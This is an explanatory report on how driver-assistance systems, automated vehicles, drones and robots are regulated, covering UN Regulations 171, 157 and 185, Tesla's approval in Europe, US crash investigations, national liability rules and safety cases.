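The 2024 text left blank most of the requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres, as well as those for hands-free driving. Governments have been filling these gaps in stages. A UN working party agreed on the latest stage, a draft known as the 02 series of amendments, in Geneva on 19–23 January 2026. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), published by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, the draft lets a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's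 confirmation. The driver may take her hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it everywhere else, including in towns.

China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked a similar question. According to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the previous one. The reply explains why the amendments came so quickly but does not answer the question. Norway also warned that hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance too close to automated driving.

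Governments adopted the 02 series of amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Such amendments normally take effect just over six months after adoption unless enough countries object, so these should apply from early 2027.

The 2024 text already called for at least three seconds' notice of a system-initiated manoeuvre where possible. That is only slightly longer than the average takeover time Zhang and colleagues found, so it would be too short for a slow driver. A driver who is already watching the road should be faster and can still steer back after the car has begun to change lanes.

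### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

The main test of these rules in Europe is the system that Tesla sold as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" and now calls Tesla Assisted Driving there. It follows a route, changes lanes and crosses junctions, in towns and on motorways, while the driver watches the road.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave the system a provisional type approval on 10 April 2026. The approval is based partly on Regulation No. 171 and partly on Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, which allows exemptions for new technology that existing rules do not fully cover. The exemption initially applied only in the Netherlands, but other EU countries could recognise it.

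RDW said it had tested the system for more than a year and a half, on its test track and on public roads. According to Global Times' *The Netherlands becomes 1st European country approving Tesla's self-driving system* (2026), RDW concluded that proper use can make "a positive contribution to road safety". RDW stressed that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains fully responsible. Marieke Martens, who had studied takeover times, warned that the system might prevent some human errors but make new ones that people would have to correct.

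In June, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres on Dutch roads with the system "without any relevant incidents", according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. This is mildly reassuring about common failures but is almost no evidence about fatal ones. In western Europe, very roughly one person dies for every 200 million kilometres driven, so 24 million kilometres of ordinary driving would probably have caused no deaths either.

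Tesla published a stronger claim in September, that its drivers had 4.1 times fewer crashes with the system than when driving manually, over 100 million kilometres in five countries. Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* notes that no independent body had audited the data.

Even an accurate crash count could mislead if people use the system mostly on safer roads. Suppose crashes happen once per million kilometres on motorways and four times per million in towns, whether or not the system is on. If owners do 90 percent of their assisted driving on motorways but 70 percent of their manual driving in towns, they will have 1.3 crashes per million kilometres with the system and 3.1 without it. The system would look 2.4 times safer even though it prevented no crashes. To rule this out, Tesla would have to compare assisted and manual driving on the same kinds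 of road.

### Objections and the vote in Brussels

Other governments objected most to speeding. Drivers could set the system to exceed the limit by up to 50 percent, to 75 kilometres per hour in a 50 zone. Sweden asked the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed this option. France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, refused it in July because a Tesla could drive at 70 in a 50 zone if the surrounding traffic was going faster. Countries that had approved the system replied that obeying the limit is the driver's responsibility.

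Regulators also disagreed about how well it drove. Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa* describes emails in which a Finnish official asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving at 80 kilometres per hour on icy roads, but a Danish official was impressed by how the system handled Copenhagen's rush hour.

In return for German support, Tesla dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe and cut the speed margin from 50 to 10 percent, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea podría votar el 15 de diciembre* (2026). Stronger driver monitoring was another concession. Even the smaller margin seems to conflict with the ban on default margins in Regulation No. 171, so the system presumably still needs its exemption.

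By late November, eleven other countries had recognised the Dutch approval, most recently Italy, whose approval runs until 10 April 2029. The Dutch approval lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but unwire.hk's *意大利成歐盟第 12 國放行 Tesla 輔助駕駛 德法西仍未批* (2026) reports that the Italian transport ministry requires them to keep both hands on it at all times. Drivers in Italy therefore cannot assume that everything the car permits is legal.

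Approval for the whole EU depends on a committee of national vehicle experts, which discussed the system in June and October without voting. Its agenda for 15 December 2026 lists the system "with possible vote". Approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The twelve countries that already allow the system have 28.6 percent, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Adding Germany would raise that to 47.1 percent, and adding France as well would raise it to 62.4 percent.

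On 4 December, Tabarot announced that France would vote in favour. Loupia (2026), in *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE*, notes that Tesla would still decide when to activate the system in France and on which cars. If Germany and all twelve countries also vote yes, Tesla will need only one more country with at least 2.6 percent of the EU's population, such as Spain, Poland or Romania. But recognising the Dutch approval does not oblige a country to vote yes, as Finland's transport agency has said publicly.

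ETSC urged governments on 1 December to vote no. According to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026), ETSC objects that RDW has not published its test criteria or results, that the committee meets in private, and that the safety data are insufficient. It also argues that some of the system's functions break the international rules. Ford's BlueCruise also obtained an exemption under Article 39, but only for certain motorways. ETSC wants a change as large as Tesla's to go through the open UN process instead.

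The objection about secrecy is strong. RDW may have excellent reasons for its decision, but outsiders, such as a cyclist in Sweden, cannot assess them without seeing its results.

If the committee rejects the system, the Netherlands must withdraw its approval within six months, and the national approvals based on it would lapse. If the committee approves the system, Article 40 requires the European Commission to start adapting the general rules to the new technology, so Tesla's exemption could help shape Regulation No. 171 for every manufacturer.

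### The United States

No US regulator approves driver-assistance systems before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. American drivers therefore get new features sooner, but regulators may find a problem only after people have crashed.

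NHTSA's longest investigation of this kind concerned Autopilot, Tesla's older system. It began in August 2021, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles, and led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023, in which Tesla added more warnings through a software update. When NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It immediately opened another inquiry into whether the update had worked, because some updated cars had crashed too.

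A driver who watches a film is plainly at fault, but if a manufacturer can predict that many drivers will do so ("foreseeable misuse"), a system that makes it easy may also be defective. NHTSA could therefore blame both the driver and the design.

NHTSA later opened two investigations of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. In October 2024 it began to examine four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened a case covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that Teslas had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. In 2024 it also began examining Ford's hands-free BlueCruise after fatal night-time collisions with stationary vehicles.

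Since January 2023, California law has prohibited manufacturers and dealers from naming or marketing partial automation in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car drives itself. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had already brought a case against Tesla in 2022 under its existing advertising rules. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was misleading and threatened a 30-day suspension of the company's licence to sell cars. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California, and the department dropped the threat in February 2026.

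By then Tesla had added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving", which was enough for California but not for Germany. The German view seems to me closer to plain English, since a car that someone must supervise is not fully self-driving.

### Does the legal category hide the risk?

Critics of these rules argue that drivers become worse at supervising as the system improves. Frank Mütze of ETSC calls it "a recipe for disaster" to have people monitor a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second. In the critics' view, the label "assistance" hides the risk, because the driver's formal duties stay the same while she becomes less able to perform them. UNECE accepts much of the premise and warns of the same effect in its introduction to Regulation No. 171.

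Supporters reply that the proper comparison is with ordinary drivers, who also get distracted. Most older cars do nothing if the driver looks at her phone for twenty seconds. A car that meets Regulation No. 171 would warn her repeatedly and then begin to stop, and it must also have emergency braking. CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, welcomed the regulation and stressed that it keeps the driver fully responsible.

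The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether monitoring drivers restores as much attention as automation removes. The insurance institute's studies covered older, simpler systems and found no clear safety benefit from partial automation beyond that of emergency braking. Tesla's figures are for a current system, but they come from the company and may reflect easier roads. Neither source is good evidence about closely monitored drivers in cars that can handle most city streets.

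Responsibility stays clear for traffic offences but is less clear for compensation. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed a young woman while its driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, but in August 2025 a jury held him two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered the company to pay about 243 million dollars, most of it in punitive damages.

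That division seems reasonable under the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability. The driver always has the authority to take over, but his ability to do so depends partly on how the manufacturer designed the warnings and what it led him to believe. Holding him solely responsible would give the manufacturer less reason to improve either.

Better crash data could settle more of the dispute than further argument about labels. American manufacturers have to report certain crashes to NHTSA, while Europe has no central public equivalent. UN members have agreed on guidance for approval authorities to share incident information through a database, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025). ETSC wants an EU agency to investigate crashes independently. France has asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely once it reaches French roads, according to Boursorama's *La France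 va soutenir l'autorisation de la technologie d'aide à la conduite*, but the company would still be collecting the evidence on its own product.

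## The law on vehicles that drive themselves

When a car performs the whole driving task, the person behind the wheel may be reading, or the seat may be empty, so the law must decide who is responsible for the driving. Regulators began with detailed rules for one kind of Level 3 feature. Newer laws mostly don't use the numbered levels and instead define roles, such as the person who must take over when asked, the company responsible for how the car drives, and the person who advises the car remotely.

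### Lane keeping under Regulation No. 157

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) contains the first international rules for automated driving. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without further commands. Once the driver activates the system, it has primary control of the vehicle, whereas under Regulation No. 171 the driver always keeps control.

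The first version allowed these systems only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Since January 2023 an amended version has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. The driver can look away from the road, but she must stay awake and in her seat with her belt on. The car checks for signs that she is available, such as blinking or moving her head.

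When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, it normally waits at least ten seconds and then begins to stop, braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 kilometres per hour, the car covers 361 metres in those ten seconds and at least another 163 while braking, so it may need more than half a kilometre to stop. The system cannot use this procedure for a sudden danger and has to brake or steer on its own.

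The regulation puts numbers on some of those dangers. If another car cuts in at a speed *v* metres per second lower, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second is time to react. If a car cuts in while travelling 20 kilometres per hour slower, *v* is 5.6 metres per second and the limit is about 0.8 seconds. An inspector can stage this on a test track to check whether the automated vehicle complies.

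Few drivers have used such systems. Mercedes received the first approval under the regulation in December 2021 for Drive Pilot, which it sold in Germany from 2022. The system worked at up to 60 kilometres per hour at first and later at up to 95. In January 2026 the company left it out of the revised S-Class, reportedly because demand was weak and the equipment expensive, and turned to a Level 2 system that also works in towns. Customers apparently preferred a car that does all the driving under their supervision to one that drives unsupervised only in traffic jams.

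### The rules of June 2026

Regulation No. 157 needed new provisions for each higher speed and each extra manoeuvre. Writing rules this way for a robotaxi in a city centre would have taken governments decades. On 24 June 2026 they adopted a more general approach, in two nearly identical texts under two treaties.

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a global technical regulation as a non-binding template. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to start the process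 of adopting some or all of it into national law, unless it decides that it cannot and explains why in writing.

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in December 2026. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but the United Nations (2026) formally notified governments on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation should therefore take effect around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the members object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, puts the membership at 62, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections, which is unlikely because everyone who voted was in favour.

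#### Two types of feature

The new rules sort driving features by whether they need a fallback user. An "ADSF-1" feature, such as one for traffic jams, may need a person to take over, while an "ADSF-2" feature never does. The first type corresponds roughly to Level 3 and the second to Levels 4 and 5, but the rules define them by what the person has to do. A private car could use an ADSF-2 feature while its owner slept in the driver's seat.

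Both types must be able to bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition", the new name for a minimal risk condition. One draft explanation suggested that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard for these stops. SAE objected, and its proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) clarifies that both types must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules when they leave their operational design domain. This matters more for a robotaxi than for a private car, because the robotaxi's passengers may have no way to move it.

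#### The competent and careful driver

An automated driving system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than average driving. Suppose ordinary drivers crash once every 500,000 kilometres, and sober, attentive and experienced drivers crash once every million. A system that crashed once every 750,000 kilometres would make the roads safer but would not meet the standard.

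The comparison also depends on what a manufacturer counts. A car might crash less often overall than a careful driver because it never hits the car in front, yet hit cyclists more often. Draft guidance, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, asks manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the benchmark, but does not presume that any one approach is better. One company could use crash statistics and another a model of human reaction times, which would make their results hard for an authority to compare.

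#### From the safety case to the road

Most of a manufacturer's work goes into a safety management system and a safety case. The safety management system is the company's own set of procedures for finding risks, assigning responsibility for them and dealing with them throughout the vehicle's life. An auditor has to examine these procedures. The safety case sets out claims about the vehicle, arguments for those claims and evidence for the arguments.

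A robotaxi company might claim that its car does not hit cyclists when turning right. It could argue that the car detects them early enough at every speed it uses for such turns. Its evidence might include thousands of simulated turns, track tests with a dummy on a bicycle, and recordings from real streets. The company would also have to show that the simulation was realistic, because the simulated turns would be worthless as evidence if glare never affected the simulated sensors.

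The authority then reviews the safety case and may run its own tests. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

Every vehicle also needs a data recorder. A May 2026 proposal for the global regulation, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), called for camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. The Uber car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so such a recording would have covered the whole period from the first detection to the impact.

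After the vehicles go on sale, the manufacturer must monitor them, promptly notify the authority of the most serious events and report periodically on wider trends. Crashes are rare, so regulators are also interested in leading indicators, which measure risky driving before anyone gets hurt. The European Commission tested some on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. The best indicator was based on the distance to the vehicle in front. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, it would rate the crash as riskier 88.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is promising, but the recordings come from human drivers, and a computer may well crash when its following distance looks fine.

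### What the drafters left open

The biggest gap concerns people who help vehicles from a distance. The text mentions both remote "intervention" and remote "interaction", but the drafters could not agree on definitions. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats both as support that the system needs with tactical decisions, such as whether to go round an obstacle, while it still does all the driving.

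In October 2026 Britain proposed dividing remote support into four kinds: switching the automated feature off until further notice, observing the fleet without driving, giving a vehicle information, and driving a vehicle. It also suggested possible new requirements for what a vehicle must do when expected help does not arrive. Such requirements seem overdue, because a robotaxi that waits in its lane for an assistant who is busy with another vehicle may be safe for its passengers but still block an ambulance.

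The handover to a fallback user also needs work. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC submitted amendments that would require an ADSF-1 feature to stop the car by itself if there is too little time for a handover. Warnings would get stronger if the user did not respond, and a film playing on the car's screen would stop as soon as the handover began. The user would also have to be in a position to operate the controls. The car would gradually reduce its own steering and braking as the user took over, and could increase them again if the user lost control. These proposals make sense because a quick takeover can still be dangerous.

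Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to choosing the manoeuvre. These systems handle traffic flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but engineers can see little of how they reach a decision. After a crash, an investigator might be unable to explain why the car turned left, even with complete camera footage.

Some drafters want to let suppliers get a driving system approved separately from the car, so that the same assessment is not repeated for each model. But the British paper on the subject warns that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker and that legal responsibility could become unclear. For example, if a supplier's software works well in a low car but badly in a tall van with different cameras, each company could blame the part of the approval that the other was responsible for.

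GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records a smaller dispute about animals. An expert from Sentient Futures proposed including them in the definition of other road users. Others answered that the draft already listed animal behaviour among the situations a system has to handle, and one objection was that a car might then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to look at the question again.

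A second phase of drafting is due to produce final proposals by January 2029. The guidance on the present text may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so the first manufacturers could apply for approval before the guidance is final.

### Who is the driver?

The UN rules decide whether a manufacturer may sell a vehicle. They do not decide who pays the fine when it runs a red light, which remains a matter for national law:

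| Place | A person sits in the driver's seat while the system drives | Nobody is in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | She is still the driver, but may turn her attention away from the road | The law gives separate duties to the vehicle's keeper, a technical supervisor and the manufacturer |
| Britain | She is the "user-in-charge" and not liable for how the vehicle drives | A licensed operator oversees the trip, and an authorised company answers for the driving |
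| Shenzhen, China | She answers for traffic violations and crashes | The owner or manager answers |
| California | She is the operator | Whoever activated the system is the operator |

#### Germany

In 2017 Germany allowed drivers to turn away from the road while a Level 3 system was driving. Someone who activates the system is still legally the driver, and has to stay alert enough to take over when the car signals her to or when obvious circumstances require it.

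A second law, in force since July 2021, covers driverless vehicles in areas that the authorities have approved. It introduced the technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre from outside it. She does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. If it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it has to stop, suggest a manoeuvre and send her enough data to judge it. If she approves, the vehicle carries it out. She is in the loop for that manoeuvre, but the vehicle acts without her for the rest of the trip, although she must be able to intervene.

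The vehicle must also check the supervisor's instructions, and if a manoeuvre would endanger people, it must refuse and bring itself to a safe stop. This is one of the few laws that require a machine to disobey the person supervising it. The requirement makes sense because the vehicle may detect a child who isn't visible on the supervisor's screen, and refusing usually causes only a delay.

#### Britain

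The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts by distinguishing vehicles that have a user-in-charge from those that don't. A user-in-charge is somebody in the vehicle who could control it but isn't doing so. She has immunity from offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding or careless driving, but remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance and whether children are wearing seat belts. If the vehicle signals her to take over, her immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out.

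This is clearer than the German rule for Level 3, under which a driver who was allowed to look away might still have to argue that nothing obvious should have made her look back. But it also makes a good deal depend on the handover, since two people who respond a second apart could be classed differently, one as a passenger and the other as a driver.

Each self-driving vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. Trips without a user-in-charge also need a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems. Regulators can fine these companies or suspend an authorisation. Under a separate act of 2018, the vehicle's insurer compensates victims first and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault. Victims therefore do not have to find out whether a sensor or the software failed.

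Much of this depends on later regulations. The government planned to begin issuing permits for pilot driverless taxi and bus services in spring 2026, and to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027. The Act's safety standard, that of careful and competent human drivers, is almost word for word the same as the UN's.

#### China

China will make its own standard, GB 44721-2026, compulsory in July 2027. China's representative told the UN drafting group that the national rules were based on the draft global regulation but added more detailed provisions. A manufacturer that prepares a safety case for Europe can therefore probably reuse much of it in China, but will have to meet further requirements there.

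The standard covers the vehicle but not liability, and some cities have written their own liability rules. In Shenzhen, since August 2022, a person in the driver's seat is responsible for a violation or crash even if the system was driving. If nobody is in that seat, the vehicle's owner or manager is responsible. Whoever is responsible can then seek compensation from the manufacturer if a defect caused the harm. This is harsher on the person behind the wheel than the British rule, because she has to pay first and prove the defect afterwards.

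#### The United States

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. As with driver assistance, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the ordinary safety standards, such as those for brakes, lights and crash protection. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a year-long comment period on new guidance, which will be voluntary and may include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance.

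NHTSA gets much of its information from an order it issued in 2021, which requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems or Level 2 assistance. Under the June 2025 version, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. They must also report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

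US states decide who may operate self-driving vehicles on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from another agency. Texas traffic law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator.

Older laws have adapted slowly to vehicles that drive themselves, and traffic fines are one example. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because it had no driver. Since July 2026 officers in the state have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead.

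Police also need to know whether the person in the driver's seat is driving, because an officer who sees someone reading at the wheel can't tell whether that person is a negligent driver or a lawful user. Japan has proposed an exterior lamp that lights up while the system is driving. It cites surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany in which about 70 percent of people wanted to be able to tell when a vehicle is driving itself.

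### A parked scooter

Suppose a robotaxi with no passengers stops behind a delivery van that blocks a narrow street. It sends a remote assistant a request for help, with a proposal to pass the van on the left. The assistant sees a clear gap in the camera picture and approves. The robotaxi drives on and crushes the front wheel of an electric scooter parked behind the van, causing 600 euros (about 700 dollars) of damage.

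In Germany, the scooter's owner can claim from the robotaxi's keeper, normally the company that runs it, and the company's insurer pays. She doesn't have to show that anybody made a mistake, because a keeper is liable for damage that arises from operating a motor vehicle.

The assistant is the technical supervisor, not the driver. She would have to pay only if she had been careless, and the keeper must insure her too. The vehicle stores the instructions it receives, so an investigator can compare what she approved with what she could see. If the scooter was plainly visible on her screen, she was probably careless. If the van hid it from the camera but the vehicle's laser scanner detected it, the manufacturer seems more likely to be at fault, and the insurer may try to recover its money from the manufacturer.

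The duty to refuse dangerous instructions would not apply, because it concerns danger to people and nobody was on the scooter. But the manufacturer also had to build a vehicle that avoids and reduces damage in general. It would be hard to defend a robotaxi that crushed an object its scanner had detected, whatever the assistant had told it.

In California, the owner generally has to prove that someone was negligent or that the product was defective. If the assistant was careless while doing her job, her employer is liable. If she was careful but the camera didn't show the scooter, the owner has to argue that the system was defective, which would take the company's data and probably an expert. That isn't worth doing for 700 dollars. The company would most likely pay to settle the claim, though it wouldn't have to.

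The federal regulator might also never hear about the crash. The scooter is worth less than the reporting threshold of 1,000 dollars, so the company would have to report the crash only if damage to the robotaxi brought the total above it. That seems a loss, because a regulator could learn from a remote assistant's harmless mistake before a similar one injures somebody. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants crash reports to record whether the vehicle was receiving remote assistance.

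Both systems place most of the burden on a company rather than the assistant, who may have had only a few seconds to act and a poor picture. That is fair if responsibility should not exceed ability. The German rule is much better for the person with the broken scooter, because she gets compensation without having to understand how the robotaxi works.

### Does a safety case amount to self-certification?

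Consumer Reports commented on the draft global regulation in February 2026, after NHTSA asked for the public's views. It approves of safety cases in principle, and notes that the draft provides for regulators to review them and possibly run tests. It worries that safety cases could become "a documentation exercise" if the United States adopted them without that review. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a company would be the only judge of its own argument that its system is safe.

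It therefore calls for NHTSA to evaluate safety cases itself or require independent experts to do so. It also raises the question of how to measure whether a system matches a competent and careful driver, and opposes letting a safety case excuse a vehicle from the ordinary safety standards.

The case of Cruise, then a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, supports the objection. In October 2023 another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a penalty of 1.5 million dollars over the reports. Regulators can hardly trust a company to assess its own safety case if it leaves the worst part of a crash out of a mandatory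 report.

Supporters of performance-based rules reply that fixed tests are worse. A fixed test covers only the situations its writers thought of, and a manufacturer can design for it. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution from the exhaust only during the test. Even without any intention to cheat, a manufacturer could produce a driving system that does well on twenty staged manoeuvres and fails another. The cut-in formula in Regulation No. 157 is precise, but it does not cover a child between parked cars, and regulators could never write a formula for every danger in a city.

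In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who heads safe autonomy research there, welcomes requirements that do not depend on a particular technology or use. He expects them to prevent the fragmented approaches that have made extra work for developers. Under such requirements, a company with a new kind of sensor can make its case without waiting for a rule change.

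These are good arguments for safety cases, but they don't answer Consumer Reports' objection that there is no reviewer. Regulation No. 185 does provide one, because an authority has to grant the approval. It is less clear how good the review will be in Europe. In September 2026 Britain listed requirements in the regulation with no matching provision for assessing them, and some assessments that match no requirement. An authority also needs engineers who can find the weak step in an argument of several thousand pages written by people who know the system far better. And if authorities keep safety cases as confidential as the Dutch authority kept its tests of Tesla's system, outsiders will have to trust the authorities' judgment.

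Regulators could reduce the problem by combining the two methods. The safety case would cover the full range of situations, and a few fixed tests would check its claims. Regulators would vary the tests from year to year so that companies could not prepare for them exactly. In a survey that Consumer Reports commissioned in December 2024, 59 percent of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" to check that a self-driving vehicle detects people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver does. A vehicle that failed such a test would have a bad safety case, though passing would not prove that the vehicle was safe.

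Monitoring vehicles after they are sold offers a further check on safety if regulators can work out the crash rate. Twelve crashes in three million kilometres would be alarming, while twelve in thirty million might be better than human driving. Consumer Reports therefore asks for both the number of crashes and the distance driven with the system on. American companies do not have to include that distance in their crash reports, so the regulator often cannot calculate the rate.

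## The law on robots and other autonomous machines

The newer laws on self-driving vehicles are based on whether a person or the vehicle is driving. No general law in Europe or the United States similarly assigns robots autonomy levels and attaches duties to each level. Legislators have instead regulated these machines by the danger they pose, where they work, how much they weigh or what they are for.

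A hospital could send a blood sample to a laboratory across town by a small pavement robot or by drone. Both machines might choose their own route and call a person only when stuck, but the rules for the robot depend mainly on its weight and speed, while those for the drone depend mainly on whether the pilot can see it and who is underneath.

### Drones, ships and surgical robots

| Machine | What mainly decides how strict the rules are | How the rules treat autonomy |
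|---|---|---|
| Drones in the EU | The risk of the particular flight | The lowest-risk category excludes flights in which the pilot cannot intervene |
| Drones in the United States | Weight, and whether the pilot can see the drone | No separate grades |
| Cargo ships | The ship's functions and how it performs them safely | A human master is responsible in every mode |
| Surgical robots in the United States | Risk class and intended use | No separate grades |

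The EU sorts drone flights into three categories. An "open" flight needs no permission, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay below 120 metres and remain in the pilot's sight. A flight that breaks one of these limits is normally "specific", and the operator must assess its risks and get an authorisation. The "certified" category covers flights about as risky as ordinary aviation, such as those carrying passengers. The category depends on the flight, so the same drone can be in the open category when it stays within the pilot's sight and in the specific category when it flies beyond it.

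EU drone law also defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, and it keeps such flights out of the open category. This is close to the definition of a human out of the loop. None of these regimes comes much closer to grading autonomy, though EU drone law has only two grades, autonomous and not autonomous.

Since 2016, the US Federal Aviation Administration has let companies fly drones of less than 55 pounds within the pilot's sight, and has granted waivers for flights out of sight. In August 2025, the agency proposed general rules for flying drones of up to 1,320 pounds beyond the pilot's sight. The rules would be stricter where more people live under the route.

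The International Maritime Organization used its four degrees of autonomy to review its existing treaties, but its later draft code for autonomous cargo ships does not set separate duties for each degree. The drafters agreed that every ship must have a human master, who need not be on board. The organisation planned a voluntary code for May 2026 and a mandatory one to take effect in January 2032.

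The FDA assesses surgical robots by their risk and intended use. Most makers obtain clearance by showing that the robot is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. In 2019 the agency warned that it had not established the safety of surgical robots for mastectomy. Classifying the robots by autonomy would not have identified this concern, because a robot under the surgeon's continuous control has the same autonomy whether it removes a breast or a gall bladder.

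Each legislature sets its own limits for pavement robots, and these vary widely. Virginia's 2017 law allowed delivery robots of up to 50 pounds to travel at up to 10 miles per hour. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows up to 550 pounds and 12 miles per hour on pavements. Without cargo, a robot at Pennsylvania's limits carries about sixteen times as much energy into a collision as one at Virginia's. South Korea has treated certified outdoor robots as pedestrians since November 2023 if they weigh no more than 500 kilograms and travel no faster than 15 kilometres per hour. Toronto banned such robots from its pavements in 2021 after disability advocates objected.

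### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, contains the most detailed general rules for robots. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers the design and sale of most powered machines with moving parts, but excludes road vehicles, ships, aircraft and machines for military or police use.

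The regulation defines "autonomous mobile machinery" but has no scale of autonomy. Such a machine has a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions, within its working area, without an operator's constant involvement. To keep people safe, the maker must either have the machine work in an enclosed zone, with guards or protective devices around the edge, or equip it to detect any person, domestic animal or obstacle nearby that could create a danger. If the risks require it, the maker must do both. A hospital can't fence off its corridors, so the delivery robot has to detect the patient on crutches and a blind visitor's guide dog.

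#### The supervisory function

Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person watch it from a distance. The supervisor need not watch all the time. The machine must alert her to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need her intervention, and must give her a complete and accurate view of its operation. She can use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate when the function is inactive.

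This puts her on the loop, with better information than many supervisors have. Under the regulation, the function may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or through a screen, so the porter who had stop buttons for six robots but no camera could not act as a supervisor.

Read literally, that condition applies to stopping as well as starting. If the camera failed, the supervisor would be unable to stop the robot remotely when she might most need to. The legislators can hardly have intended this. A sensible manufacturer would make the robot stop by itself when the picture disappears, and the regulation separately requires that a lost network connection not create a hazard.

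The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives an order. If she sends the robot to a safe place by the linen room and a patient is standing in the way, the robot must still detect and avoid the patient. Germany's law on driverless vehicles has a similar rule.

#### Machines that change their own behaviour

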